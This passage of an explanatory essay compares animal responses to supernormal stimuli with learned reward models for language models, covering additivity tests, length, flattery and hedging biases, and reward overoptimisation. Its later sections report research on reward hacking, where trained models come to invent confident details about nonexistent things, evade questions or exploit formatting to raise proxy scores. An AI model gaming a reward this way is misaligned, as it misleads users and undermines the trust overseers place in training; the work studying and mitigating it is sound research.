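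An effect can also level off without falling. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that herring gulls consistently chose the lighter of two grey eggs but did not reliably prefer a white egg to darker ones. Saturation would explain this if grey eggs of a certain lightness already had nearly the maximum effect. A peak in the effect of lightness, or a separate dislike of white, could also explain it. If the effect saturates, gulls should be indifferent among the lightest eggs, but if it peaks, enough trials should show that they choose the best grey over white.

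Fear works differently because it belongs to another response. The Groningen researchers invoked it when gulls hesitated over giant eggs. Suppose a bird's attraction to an egg of size x is 2x and its fear is 0.1x². The difference,

**attraction − fear = 2x − 0.1x²,**

rises until x reaches 10 and then falls, although attraction itself never stops rising. If the bird became used to large objects, the fear term would shrink and its preferred size should increase. A peak in attraction would stay where it was. This would give researchers a way to test explanations based on fear.

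Practical limits can restrict a response without changing the preference behind it. Lorenz described an oystercatcher that tried to brood an egg too large for it to stand astride. The bird could not brood the egg but still preferred it. If such objects were common in nature, selection would favour birds that rejected them, and the score might evolve an upper limit. The animals that produce a signal are also limited. A male fish needs more food and time to grow larger, so females may rarely meet males as large as the ones they would most like to follow.

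Physical links between features impose another limit. The derivation assumes that each feature can take its best value regardless of the others, but the features of a baby's face share a limited space. The highest-scoring face is therefore a compromise, even if each feature's effect, taken alone, would keep growing as the feature was exaggerated.

### Female sticklebacks and oversized males

W. J. Rowland tested an open-ended preference in 1989 by offering female three-spined sticklebacks two dummy males of different sizes, the larger 25% longer than the largest males in the females' own marine population. A carousel moved both dummies in a rough imitation of a courting male's circling, and Rowland measured how much each female followed each one. The females followed the larger dummy more. If they had scored males by closeness to a typical male, they should have preferred a dummy of normal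 size.

The preference was only partial. Females divided their following between the dummies in proportion to size, and the best predictor was the area each dummy presented to view. If A and B are the areas of the larger and smaller dummies,

**share of following directed at the larger = A ÷ (A + B).**

If one dummy is 25% longer than another of the same shape, its area is 56% larger, so under the area rule it should get about 61% of the following. Dividing the following in proportion to length would give it 56%. The area rule has the form that Delius wanted to fit to the gulls' choices, in which preference depends on the difference between two values. Here each value is the logarithm of an area, since a dummy's share, A ÷ (A + B), depends only on log A − log B. Doubling the area always raises the logarithm by the same amount. The logarithm therefore never peaks, but it rises more slowly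 as area grows, so an extra square centimetre has less effect on a large dummy's share than on a small one's.

Females that followed a lot and females that followed little showed the same partial preference. This suggests that readiness affected how much a female followed but not how she weighed size, which is consistent with the formula where readiness acts separately from the features.

The experiment supports the account's claim about rising effects. It varied only size, so it could not test whether the effect of size adds to those of colour or movement. It also did not establish how far the preference extends, and females might turn away from a male twice the normal length. A larger dummy may also be more visible, which would fit Rowland's suggestion that the preference has a perceptual basis. In that case, females need not have evolved a rule that large males make better mates. Rowland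 pointed out that such a bias could favour larger males without any change in female preference.

Other sticklebacks seem to judge a mate's size by how far it is from their own. Conte and Schluter (2013) discuss pairs of species that share a lake, one feeding near the bottom and the other in open water. In the pair from Paxton Lake, and in two others that evolved independently, mating became less likely as the size difference between male and female increased. Size is tied to diet and age in wild fish, so Conte and Schluter altered body size before testing mate choice. A female in one of these lakes may have good reason to avoid a male of the wrong size, because he may belong to the other species. Rowland's females came from a marine population and may have had less need for an upper limit on male size. If so, the shape of a female's preference depends on which mistakes were harmful to her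 ancestors, and even closely related fish can differ in whether exaggeration attracts them.

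## How far learned reward models add up features

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. It learns its weights from comparisons, whereas evolution and experience set the weights in an animal's score. Developers show people, or another AI model, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher, then use it to train a language model or to choose among its outputs.

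### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt,

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).**

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. It is about 0.05 if the preferred answer leads by 3 points and about 3.05 if it trails by 3.

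This is the kind of model Delius wanted to fit to the gulls' choices, with a particular curve for F. It also fixes the scale, because r_A − r_B is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, as in Rasch's model. Each extra point of difference therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Scores have no floor or ceiling, and a reward model's responses don't weaken with repetition, unlike those of Seitz's fish. Testing whether features add should therefore be much easier than it was with animals.

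### What the last layer guarantees

A typical reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, φ, and computes the score from it:

**r = w·φ(prompt, answer) + b**

The dot means multiplying each number in φ by its weight in w and adding the products, and b is a constant. The score is therefore a weighted sum of last-layer features, whatever the model has learned. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used model, φ has 4,096 numbers.

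This is little evidence that features people can name add up, because the layers that produce φ are not linear. One number in φ might be high only when an answer is both long and flattering. Length and flattery would then interact, even though the last layer only adds. Similarly, any response to a dummy can be called additive if every combination of markings counts as its own feature.

One result in Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, is easy to misread for this reason. Nadaf found directions in the Skywork model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as agreement and formality, and added different amounts of each. The score changed along clean straight lines. But by default the method makes the change at the last layer, where for a direction v and an amount α

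**w·(φ + αv) = w·φ + α(w·v),**

which is a straight line for any v. The slopes for all six concepts were also 2.8 to 2.95 times the direction's alignment with w, nearly the constant ratio that the formula requires. The experiment confirms the arithmetic of the last layer. It does not show that rewriting an answer to sound more agreeable adds a fixed amount to its score.

Nadaf also split the score into contributions from 64 components of the network, which add up exactly to the score, and then replaced each component's output to see how much the score changed. For one pair of answers, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing one in the first layer had the largest effect, 30.3 points. Later layers build on what earlier ones compute, so the size of a component's contribution does not show how much replacing its output would change the score. The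 comparison used only three pairs of answers per model.

### Scores built from named attributes

One way to test how well named attributes predict people's preferences is to build a score from them alone. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used 13 attributes, such as factuality, readability and repetitiveness, plus the answer's length. A language model graded each answer on each attribute. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a two-way choice from a weighted sum, then found the weights that best predicted people's preferences.

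They compared this score with an ordinary reward model by using each to pick the best of 16 answers. Another language model, standing in for human judges, then compared each pick with a random answer from the same 16.

| Score used to pick the answer | Wins on assistant conversations | Wins on forum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted attributes, graded by GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Weighted attributes, graded by Flan-T5 | 74% | 58% |
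| Ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5 | 59% | 56% |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison because they use the same underlying model and data. The weighted sum did clearly better on conversations and about equally well on forum questions, even though the ordinary model could combine features in any way.

That is only weak evidence against interactions. With at most 20,000 comparisons to learn from, a large network may not learn interactions well. Helpfulness was also one of the 13 attributes, and a language model that grades helpfulness can take any interaction into account before the scores are added. A stricter test would add the 91 products of pairs of attributes to the regression and see whether it predicted new choices better.

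A year later, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the weights depend on the prompt. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings of an answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network sees only the prompt and decides how much each rating counts:

**score = g₁(prompt) × rating₁ + … + g₁₉(prompt) × rating₁₉**

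Safety can then have a large weight for a dangerous request and a small one for a maths problem, but for any one prompt the score is still a weighted sum of the ratings. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so a long answer would have earned credit for its length many times. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating before adding them up.

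ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. The ordinary reward model it was built on scored 83.6. But ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings, not just from choices between answers, so the gain may not depend on its weights changing with the prompt. Testing a version with fixed weights would separate the two explanations.

Later work has used more attributes. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits a weighted sum of 87 attributes to the choices of 19 LLM judges, which are language models prompted to compare answers. It also finds that the relation between attributes and the reference labels depends on the dataset. For formatting, the relation even reverses, so a single weight cannot fit both kinds of data. The reversal is only a correlation, though, and lists may just happen to accompany good answers in one dataset and poor ones in another.

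*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) comes closer to claiming that features interact. It adds an answer's length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and signs of refusal to a text model. Adding all the features improved predictions far more than adding any one of them, which the paper attributes partly to interaction effects. Purely additive effects could also explain this, since several separate contributions should beat one. Evidence for interactions would have to show that a model with interactions predicts better than the best weighted sum of the same features.

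### Changing one attribute at a time

Weights fitted to existing answers can mislead because attributes are correlated. Long answers tend to contain more information, so a weight on length may reflect information instead. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore edited answers, much as ethologists altered dummies. They had a language model exaggerate one of five attributes at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness), using answers to 100 questions for each attribute.

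Rewriting an answer to exaggerate a feature can also change other things, so the exaggerated answer was rewritten again without the exaggeration, and the two rewrites were compared. This method comes from *RATE* (2024). The Groningen researchers faced the same problem when their painted copies were less attractive than real eggs. Comparing two rewrites avoids it because both are artificial in the same way.

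The four reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. For lists, they disagreed with the majority of three human judges in only about 15% of pairs, so people largely share that preference. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half. The training data may be part of the cause. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and a reward model could learn and exaggerate that slight preference.

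The longer version won about three in five pairs. If extra length added a fixed amount to every score, it would have won all of them or none. The edits may have changed other things as well, or the effect of length may depend on the answer. In the second case, features could still add up, because the score for length could rise to a peak and then fall, so that extra length helps short answers and hurts long ones. The result could also come from averaging over models, if some favour length and others do not.

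Reward models differ in how far they add up features. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477 words).

| Reward model | Preferred the correct answer when concise | Preferred the correct answer when padded |
|---|---|---|
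| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it scored longer answers higher. The other models scored them lower, probably because their developers had selected training data to remove the earlier bias towards length and had overcorrected. The design includes only three of the four versions needed for a two-by-two test. It lacks a padded wrong answer, so it cannot show whether padding lowers the scores of right and wrong answers by the same amount.

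Length may not be a single feature. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three of five LLM judges favoured padded answers, one slightly disfavoured them and one was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was instead a cut-off version of the longer one, all five chose the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. The value of extra words depends on their content, much as the value of red to a male stickleback depends on where it is.

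In *BiasReducer* (2026), the attribute corrections that most improved a reward model's accuracy differed between datasets and between models.

### Features found inside the network

In all these tests, researchers chose the attributes in advance. A sparse autoencoder can suggest others. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature and give it a label. If the autoencoder rebuilds φ well, the score is approximately

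**r ≈ constant + Σ (activity of feature i) × (w·direction of feature i),**

so every labelled feature has a weight that anyone can read off.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) makes the score a weighted sum by placing a linear layer directly on the dictionary features. *SparseRM* (2025) instead feeds selected features through a small non-linear network, so its score need not be a weighted sum. Training both kinds of output layer on the same features would be a good test of whether adding them is enough. If the non-linear one predicted new choices no better than the linear one, interactions between features would add little to the prediction.

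In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders on seven human preference datasets and found that a small number of interpretable features explained much of the data. Those features may not be simple, however. An autoencoder can learn a separate feature for "flattering refusal", and the score would then be additive in the autoencoder's features but not in flattery and refusal.

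Attempts to remove unwanted features provide indirect evidence that features contribute independently. *SteerRM* (2026) uses autoencoder features to reduce the influence of style. It notes that many reward models perform near chance on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where style points towards the wrong answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, addressed the same problem by weighting some training pairs more heavily than others. Accuracy on the hard part rose by 14.2 percentage points, compared with 13.2 for SteerRM, while overall accuracy held steady. This is roughly what one would expect if style and correctness made separate contributions, but the separation was incomplete, because accuracy on some safety questions fell.

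Reward models also respond to differences that no sensible list of attributes would include. According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, they often reverse their preference after a change that preserves meaning, such as a paraphrase. That change would hardly affect a score that only added up attributes like factuality and politeness.

### Two attributes at once

No published study seems to have changed two attributes of an answer, separately and together, and reported a trained reward model's average score for all four versions. The closest is Fein and colleagues' work on hedging, which put a phrase expressing doubt in front of correct and wrong answers and counted how often a model preferred the version without the phrase. If hedging always lowered the score by the same amount, the model should prefer the direct version equally often whether the answer was right or wrong.

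These are the results for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which showed the largest differences. The middle two columns split the correct answers into those the model had ranked above the wrong ones and those it had not.

| Question set | Direct version preferred: correct answer, ranked first | Direct version preferred: correct answer, not ranked first | Direct version preferred: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
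| School maths | 99.9% | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 95.8% | 82.3% | 71.7% |
| PlausibleQA (factual questions) | 84.6% | 23.5% | 37.4% |
| BigBench (mixed tasks) | 98.4% | 90.5% | 91.5% |

On the factual questions, hedging usually lowered the score of a correct answer that the model had ranked first and usually raised the score of one it had ranked lower. This looks like a reversal that no rescaling of the scores can make additive. The other models rarely showed an outright reversal, but their preference for directness was usually weaker when the correct answer was ranked lower. Across all five models and four question sets, this was true in 19 of 20 cases, and in the remaining case the preference was 100% for both groups of answers.

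Selection could produce some of this without any interaction. The direct answer's score affects both its rank and its comparison with the hedged version. Direct answers that rank first do so partly because their exact wording happened to score well, so they will tend to beat their hedged versions more often.

The wrong answers avoid this problem because nobody sorted them by rank. Among them, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the direct version for 94% of maths questions but only 37% of factual ones. The weight it gives to hedging therefore seems to change sign with the type of question. A fixed list of weights could not allow for that, but ArmoRM could, because its weights depend on the prompt.

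Agreement with the user provides another test of whether reward models add up features. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added the user's own guess to the prompt. When the guess was wrong, the five models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. A sum can explain this, because credit for agreeing sometimes outweighs credit for being right. When the guess was right, both credits favoured the correct answer, so a model that simply added them should have preferred it every time. One model did so in 99.6% of cases, but three others did so in 84% to 96%, and DeBERTa in only 60%. Adding the guess must therefore have done more than give a fixed bonus for agreement.

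In another experiment, they identified directions in φ for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, then deleted these separately and together. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers fell by 0.61, 3.04 and 3.74 points when they deleted one kind at a time, a total of 7.39, but by only 5.16 when they deleted all of them. Since the last layer is linear, the separate reductions would have added exactly if the directions had been at right angles. The shortfall means that the directions overlap, so the separate deletions count the shared part more than once. The experiment therefore cannot test whether the features themselves add, for example whether hedging lowers the scores of longer answers more.

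In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) kept the text fixed and told an LLM judge to give one attribute, such as length or formality, more or less weight than usual. If the two instructions raised and lowered that weight by the same amount, a weighted sum would move the score equally far in opposite directions. Instead, the part of the change common to both instructions was 0.61 to 0.91 times as large as the part that went in opposite directions, depending on how strongly the instructions were worded. The judge may have changed the weight by unequal amounts, or the instructions may have affected more than that one weight. The experiment varied one attribute at a time, so it cannot show whether two attributes interact.

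The missing experiment would not be difficult, because language models can already add or remove a chosen attribute well. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an automated judge gave such edits average marks above 9 out of 10. A researcher could prepare a plain answer, one with a list, one with flattery and one with both, all rewritten the same number of times. Suppose their average scores were 1.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 2.1. If the effects added, the last would score 2.5, so the interaction would be −0.4, and the odds of that answer beating any given rival would be about a third lower than addition implies. If the interaction varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 prompts would give a standard error of 0.2, barely small enough to detect it, and 400 would reduce the error to 0.1.

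## What happens when a learned reward score is maximised

Developers train a reward model on ordinary answers, then use it to produce higher-scoring ones. At first, these tend to be better. With enough optimisation, the score can keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

### Proxy scores and gold scores

The first careful measurements came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. Then they raised the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

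They pushed in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual measure of how far either method has moved the answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

**KL = Σ P(answer) × log(P(answer) ÷ Q(answer)),**

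where Q is an answer's original probability and P its new one. Suppose a model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 tries, and training raises this to once in 10 without changing the relative chances of the other answers. The KL divergence is then 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For best-of-n it is about log n − 1 when n is large, so picking the best of 1,000 answers costs about 6 nats.

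With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score well:

**best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)**

**reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)**

Here α reflects the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values), the gold score for best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 answers, after rising by 1.25.

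Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more pressure before quality fell. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gave better answers initially, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

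One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, its top answer was about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored this higher than the sponge, so the gold model can be wrong too. These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from another model, and people's real preferences may differ from both.

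### What grows under pressure

Developers usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during reinforcement learning, to keep the language model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues left this penalty out of most runs, having found that it acted much like stopping early. With a penalty, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a plateau instead of a collapse. They measured the share of the proxy's gain that lacked a matching gain in gold score:

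**unsupported share = 1 − (gain in gold score ÷ gain in proxy score)**

By the end of training, the empty share of the gain was 41% to 66%, depending on the pair of models. In one run it rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600, so most of the later gain was empty. The gold score hardly fell, except in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. The language models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

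The habits that grew during training depended on the reward model. Neither reward model's scores distinguished true answers from false ones. The one built on the language model Qwen gave high scores to confident details, while the one built on Llama rewarded displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The researchers tested the trained language models with ordinary factual questions and with questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist.

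| Language model | Reward model used in training | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None yet | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The tendency to adopt a user's wrong suggestion hardly changed, because neither proxy scored it higher. Maximising a score therefore amplifies only the flaws in a language model that have a positive weight, as expected from a weighted sum.

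Wang and colleagues then removed one habit at a time from the finished answers. Formatting explained 35% of the unsupported gain when both models were Qwen, but at most 4% under the Llama proxy. Length was associated with 14% to 30%. These shares overlap, and together they account for at most about half of the unsupported gain.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted the results of these methods. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

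The amount of preference data sets a limit on the safe amount of pressure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true quality is at most

**σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),**

where σ is the spread of true quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1%, then 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.9σ, and 300,000 allow 4.2σ. Beyond about 4 nats in the first case and 9 in the second, extra pressure cannot raise this limit. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gold score rose roughly with √log M, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. A hundredfold increase in data thus buys a modest improvement.

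### The answers that score highest

Ethologists could test only a limited number of dummies, but a computer can test every short answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text, and some of the vocabularies contain about 256,000. A model built on Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" first, with a score of 4.56. Another model by the same developer ranked "freedom" above "love".

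Longer answers are too numerous to test one by one, so the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the Gemma-based model and the same question, it found "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, the markup for bold text, which scored 9.05. The asterisks may add about 4.5 points to any answer, or they may raise the score only beside a suitable word. Scoring the asterisks alone would be a first step towards finding out. For a similar question without the one-word limit, the algorithm found an ungrammatical string that began "Ultimate answer & undervalued" and scored 9.68.

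A high-scoring string matters in practice only if a language model can come to produce it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a similar search on another reward model. The best string it found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Picking the best of a million ordinary answers produces slightly less divergence and raises the reward far more. A KL penalty is therefore a good defence against gibberish of this kind.

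Fluent answers that score too high are a more realistic danger. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes looking for them by training a language model to write answers that one reward model scores high and another scores low. Disagreement is a sign that an answer is unlike the models' training data, and such answers can be used as new training examples. The method cannot find mistakes that both models make.

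### A proxy that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when maximising an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A machine maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

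If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores ends at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could give up a little more of it to gain more of an attribute the proxy includes. Suppose also that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough. Then the true value ends up below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the machine optimises.

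Their example is a website that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path from invented starting values.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
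|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises and then falls, much as the gold score did in the early experiments, while the proxy only rises. The loss in this table is limited because the ignored attributes stop at zero, and it could be unlimited only if they could keep falling.

Both the proxy and the true value are plain sums here. A proxy that added up all four attributes would lead to the best state, with 5 of each, so the harm comes from the missing terms, not from adding. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their result holds for a family of additive values and costs, as long as each attribute has diminishing returns.

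A reward model reads the whole answer, so its designers have not excluded any attribute, but the model can still give one almost no weight. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion had gold scores 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower than answers that did not, but scored about the same on the proxies. The proxies gave almost no weight to truth, and language models replaced it with confident details or evasions.

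### Rare errors and the KL penalty

A reward model can also include the right attributes and still make errors. Suppose

**proxy score = true quality + error.**

If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, an answer with a proxy score 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, and the other 2 points are error. Selecting more strongly for the proxy score still improves answers on average. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind cannot explain why the gold score falls.

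The outcome depends largely on how common huge errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy's scores for the original language model's answers are heavy-tailed, a policy (a way of choosing answers) can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily close to zero.

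A new policy can raise the average score by giving an extremely high-scoring answer extremely rarely. In this invented comparison of two reward models, the original chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for the heavy-tailed model and e^(−t) for the light-tailed one. The new policy raises that chance to 1/t, which adds at least about one point to the average score whatever t is.

| Score t | New chance of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
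|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.68 nats |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 nats | 0.99 nats |

With a heavy tail, the penalty vanishes and so offers no protection. If true quality is light-tailed, its average stays where it began, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that policies with this result exist, but training does not necessarily produce one.

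They also prove that weakening the penalty makes average quality grow without limit if quality has no upper limit and quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. The result requires independence. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only middling answers have any error. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks out middling answers whose errors raise their scores, because excellent answers are even rarer.

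The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed, so catastrophic Goodhart probably did not cause the falling gold scores in the earlier experiments. They suspect dependence instead, meaning that the answers a proxy overrates most also tend to be worse than average. But they sampled tens of thousands of strings, so they cannot rule out rarer and larger errors.

### How well the remedies work

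Capping the reward removes the incentive to chase rare extremes. Suppose one language model always earns 2 points, and another earns 0 nine times in ten and 30 the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, 3 against 2. With a cap of 5, its average drops to 0.5. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that a lower cap, like a stronger KL penalty, reduced the proxy score but improved the answers. Rewards that rose quickly at first and then levelled off gradually worked best. A cap can do harm when the extremes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would have no incentive to avoid a huge loss if the reward did not reflect its size.

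Another remedy is to combine several reward models in an ensemble. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine their scores: take the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Averaging works when the models make different mistakes. But the average of several weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a feature that every model overvalues stays overvalued. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes this limit. Ensembles do better when their members differ from the start of pretraining, but some failures remain because all the members share them.

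Wang and colleagues compared several remedies on one pair of models. They also tried audits, which replaced the proxy score with the gold score for some answers and penalised the language model if the proxy score was too far above the gold score. Two other language models then judged how often the final answers were better than those from before reinforcement learning.

| Remedy | Share of comparisons won |
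|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two reward models | 61.4% |
| Random audits of 2% of answers, heavy fines | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 20% of answers, light fines | 71.4% |
| Audits of about 8% of answers, chosen where two reward models disagreed | 73.1% |

The length penalty and the ensemble made the answers worse than using no remedy. The ensemble result comes from only two proxies and two training runs, so it does not show that larger ensembles fail. Frequent light fines did better than rare heavy ones with the same expected fine, partly because a few enormous fines made training erratic. Outside such an experiment there is no gold model to check against, so each audit would need a careful human judgement or some other trustworthy check.

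Developers can also collect new comparisons on the latest answers and retrain the reward model before continuing. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the reinforcement-learning curve predicts that dividing a total distance d into k rounds adds

**β × d × log k**

to the final gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 10 (invented values), a single round ends at 0.8, well past its peak, and four rounds end at 6.3. Those assumptions are generous. In later rounds there may be less left to improve, and in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues (2025), as Wang and colleagues summarise them, retraining reduced overoptimisation by less and less. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that the problem persists.

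Collecting more comparisons before training also helps. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 answers, the unsupported share of the gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

### Which failures come from adding

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to separate the causes. A language model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a fair one 49% and a poor one 2%, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is a weighted sum,

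**reward = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × spurious score.**

Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the poor answer and 0 for the others. The poor answer then earns 0.64, more than the good answer's 0.54. Training with a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to total 1.

| Pressure | Share of poor answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
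| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.82 |
| Strong (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate pressure mostly replaces fair answers with good ones. Strong pressure finds the rare answer with the highest reward.

Addition contributes to this failure because it lets a surplus of one feature make up for a lack of another, as extra size made up for poor proportions in the gulls' eggs. If the reward multiplied the two instead, say as quality × (1 + ⅔ × spurious score), the poor answer would get 0.67 against 0.9 and strong pressure would do no harm. But the wrong weight is the more basic fault, because a large enough spurious score would still give the poor answer the higher reward, and removing the spurious term would solve the problem without giving up addition.

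Each cause needs a different test. If adding the features causes the failure, a reward model that allows interactions between the same features should do better under the same optimisation pressure. If a feature is missing, supplying it should help, for instance by giving the reward model a way to check facts. If the problem is unfamiliar answers, new comparisons between such answers should help. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of this last cause. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so a proxy learns to reward length and continues to do so after the benefit has ended.

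This evidence suggests that the invented details in the Qwen experiment come mainly from a missing feature, and that the strings of asterisks come mainly from unfamiliar inputs. None of these experiments isolates the effect of adding features together. All the proxies were neural networks that could have learned interactions between features, and maximising their scores still led to overoptimisation.

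### Reward models and releasing mechanisms

An answer that scores highest because it has an excess of a few features resembles a supernormal stimulus. Christian and colleagues come closest to drawing this analogy. They call their highest-scoring strings "superstimuli", but they are comparing the strings with images that strongly activate computer-vision networks, not with animal behaviour.

| | Innate releasing mechanism | Reward model |
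|---|---|---|
| Where the features come from | Natural selection, sometimes adjusted by experience | Pretraining on text, then comparisons between answers |
| How they combine | Nearly a sum in some cases, with interactions in others | A sum in the last layer, over features that earlier layers combine in non-linear ways |
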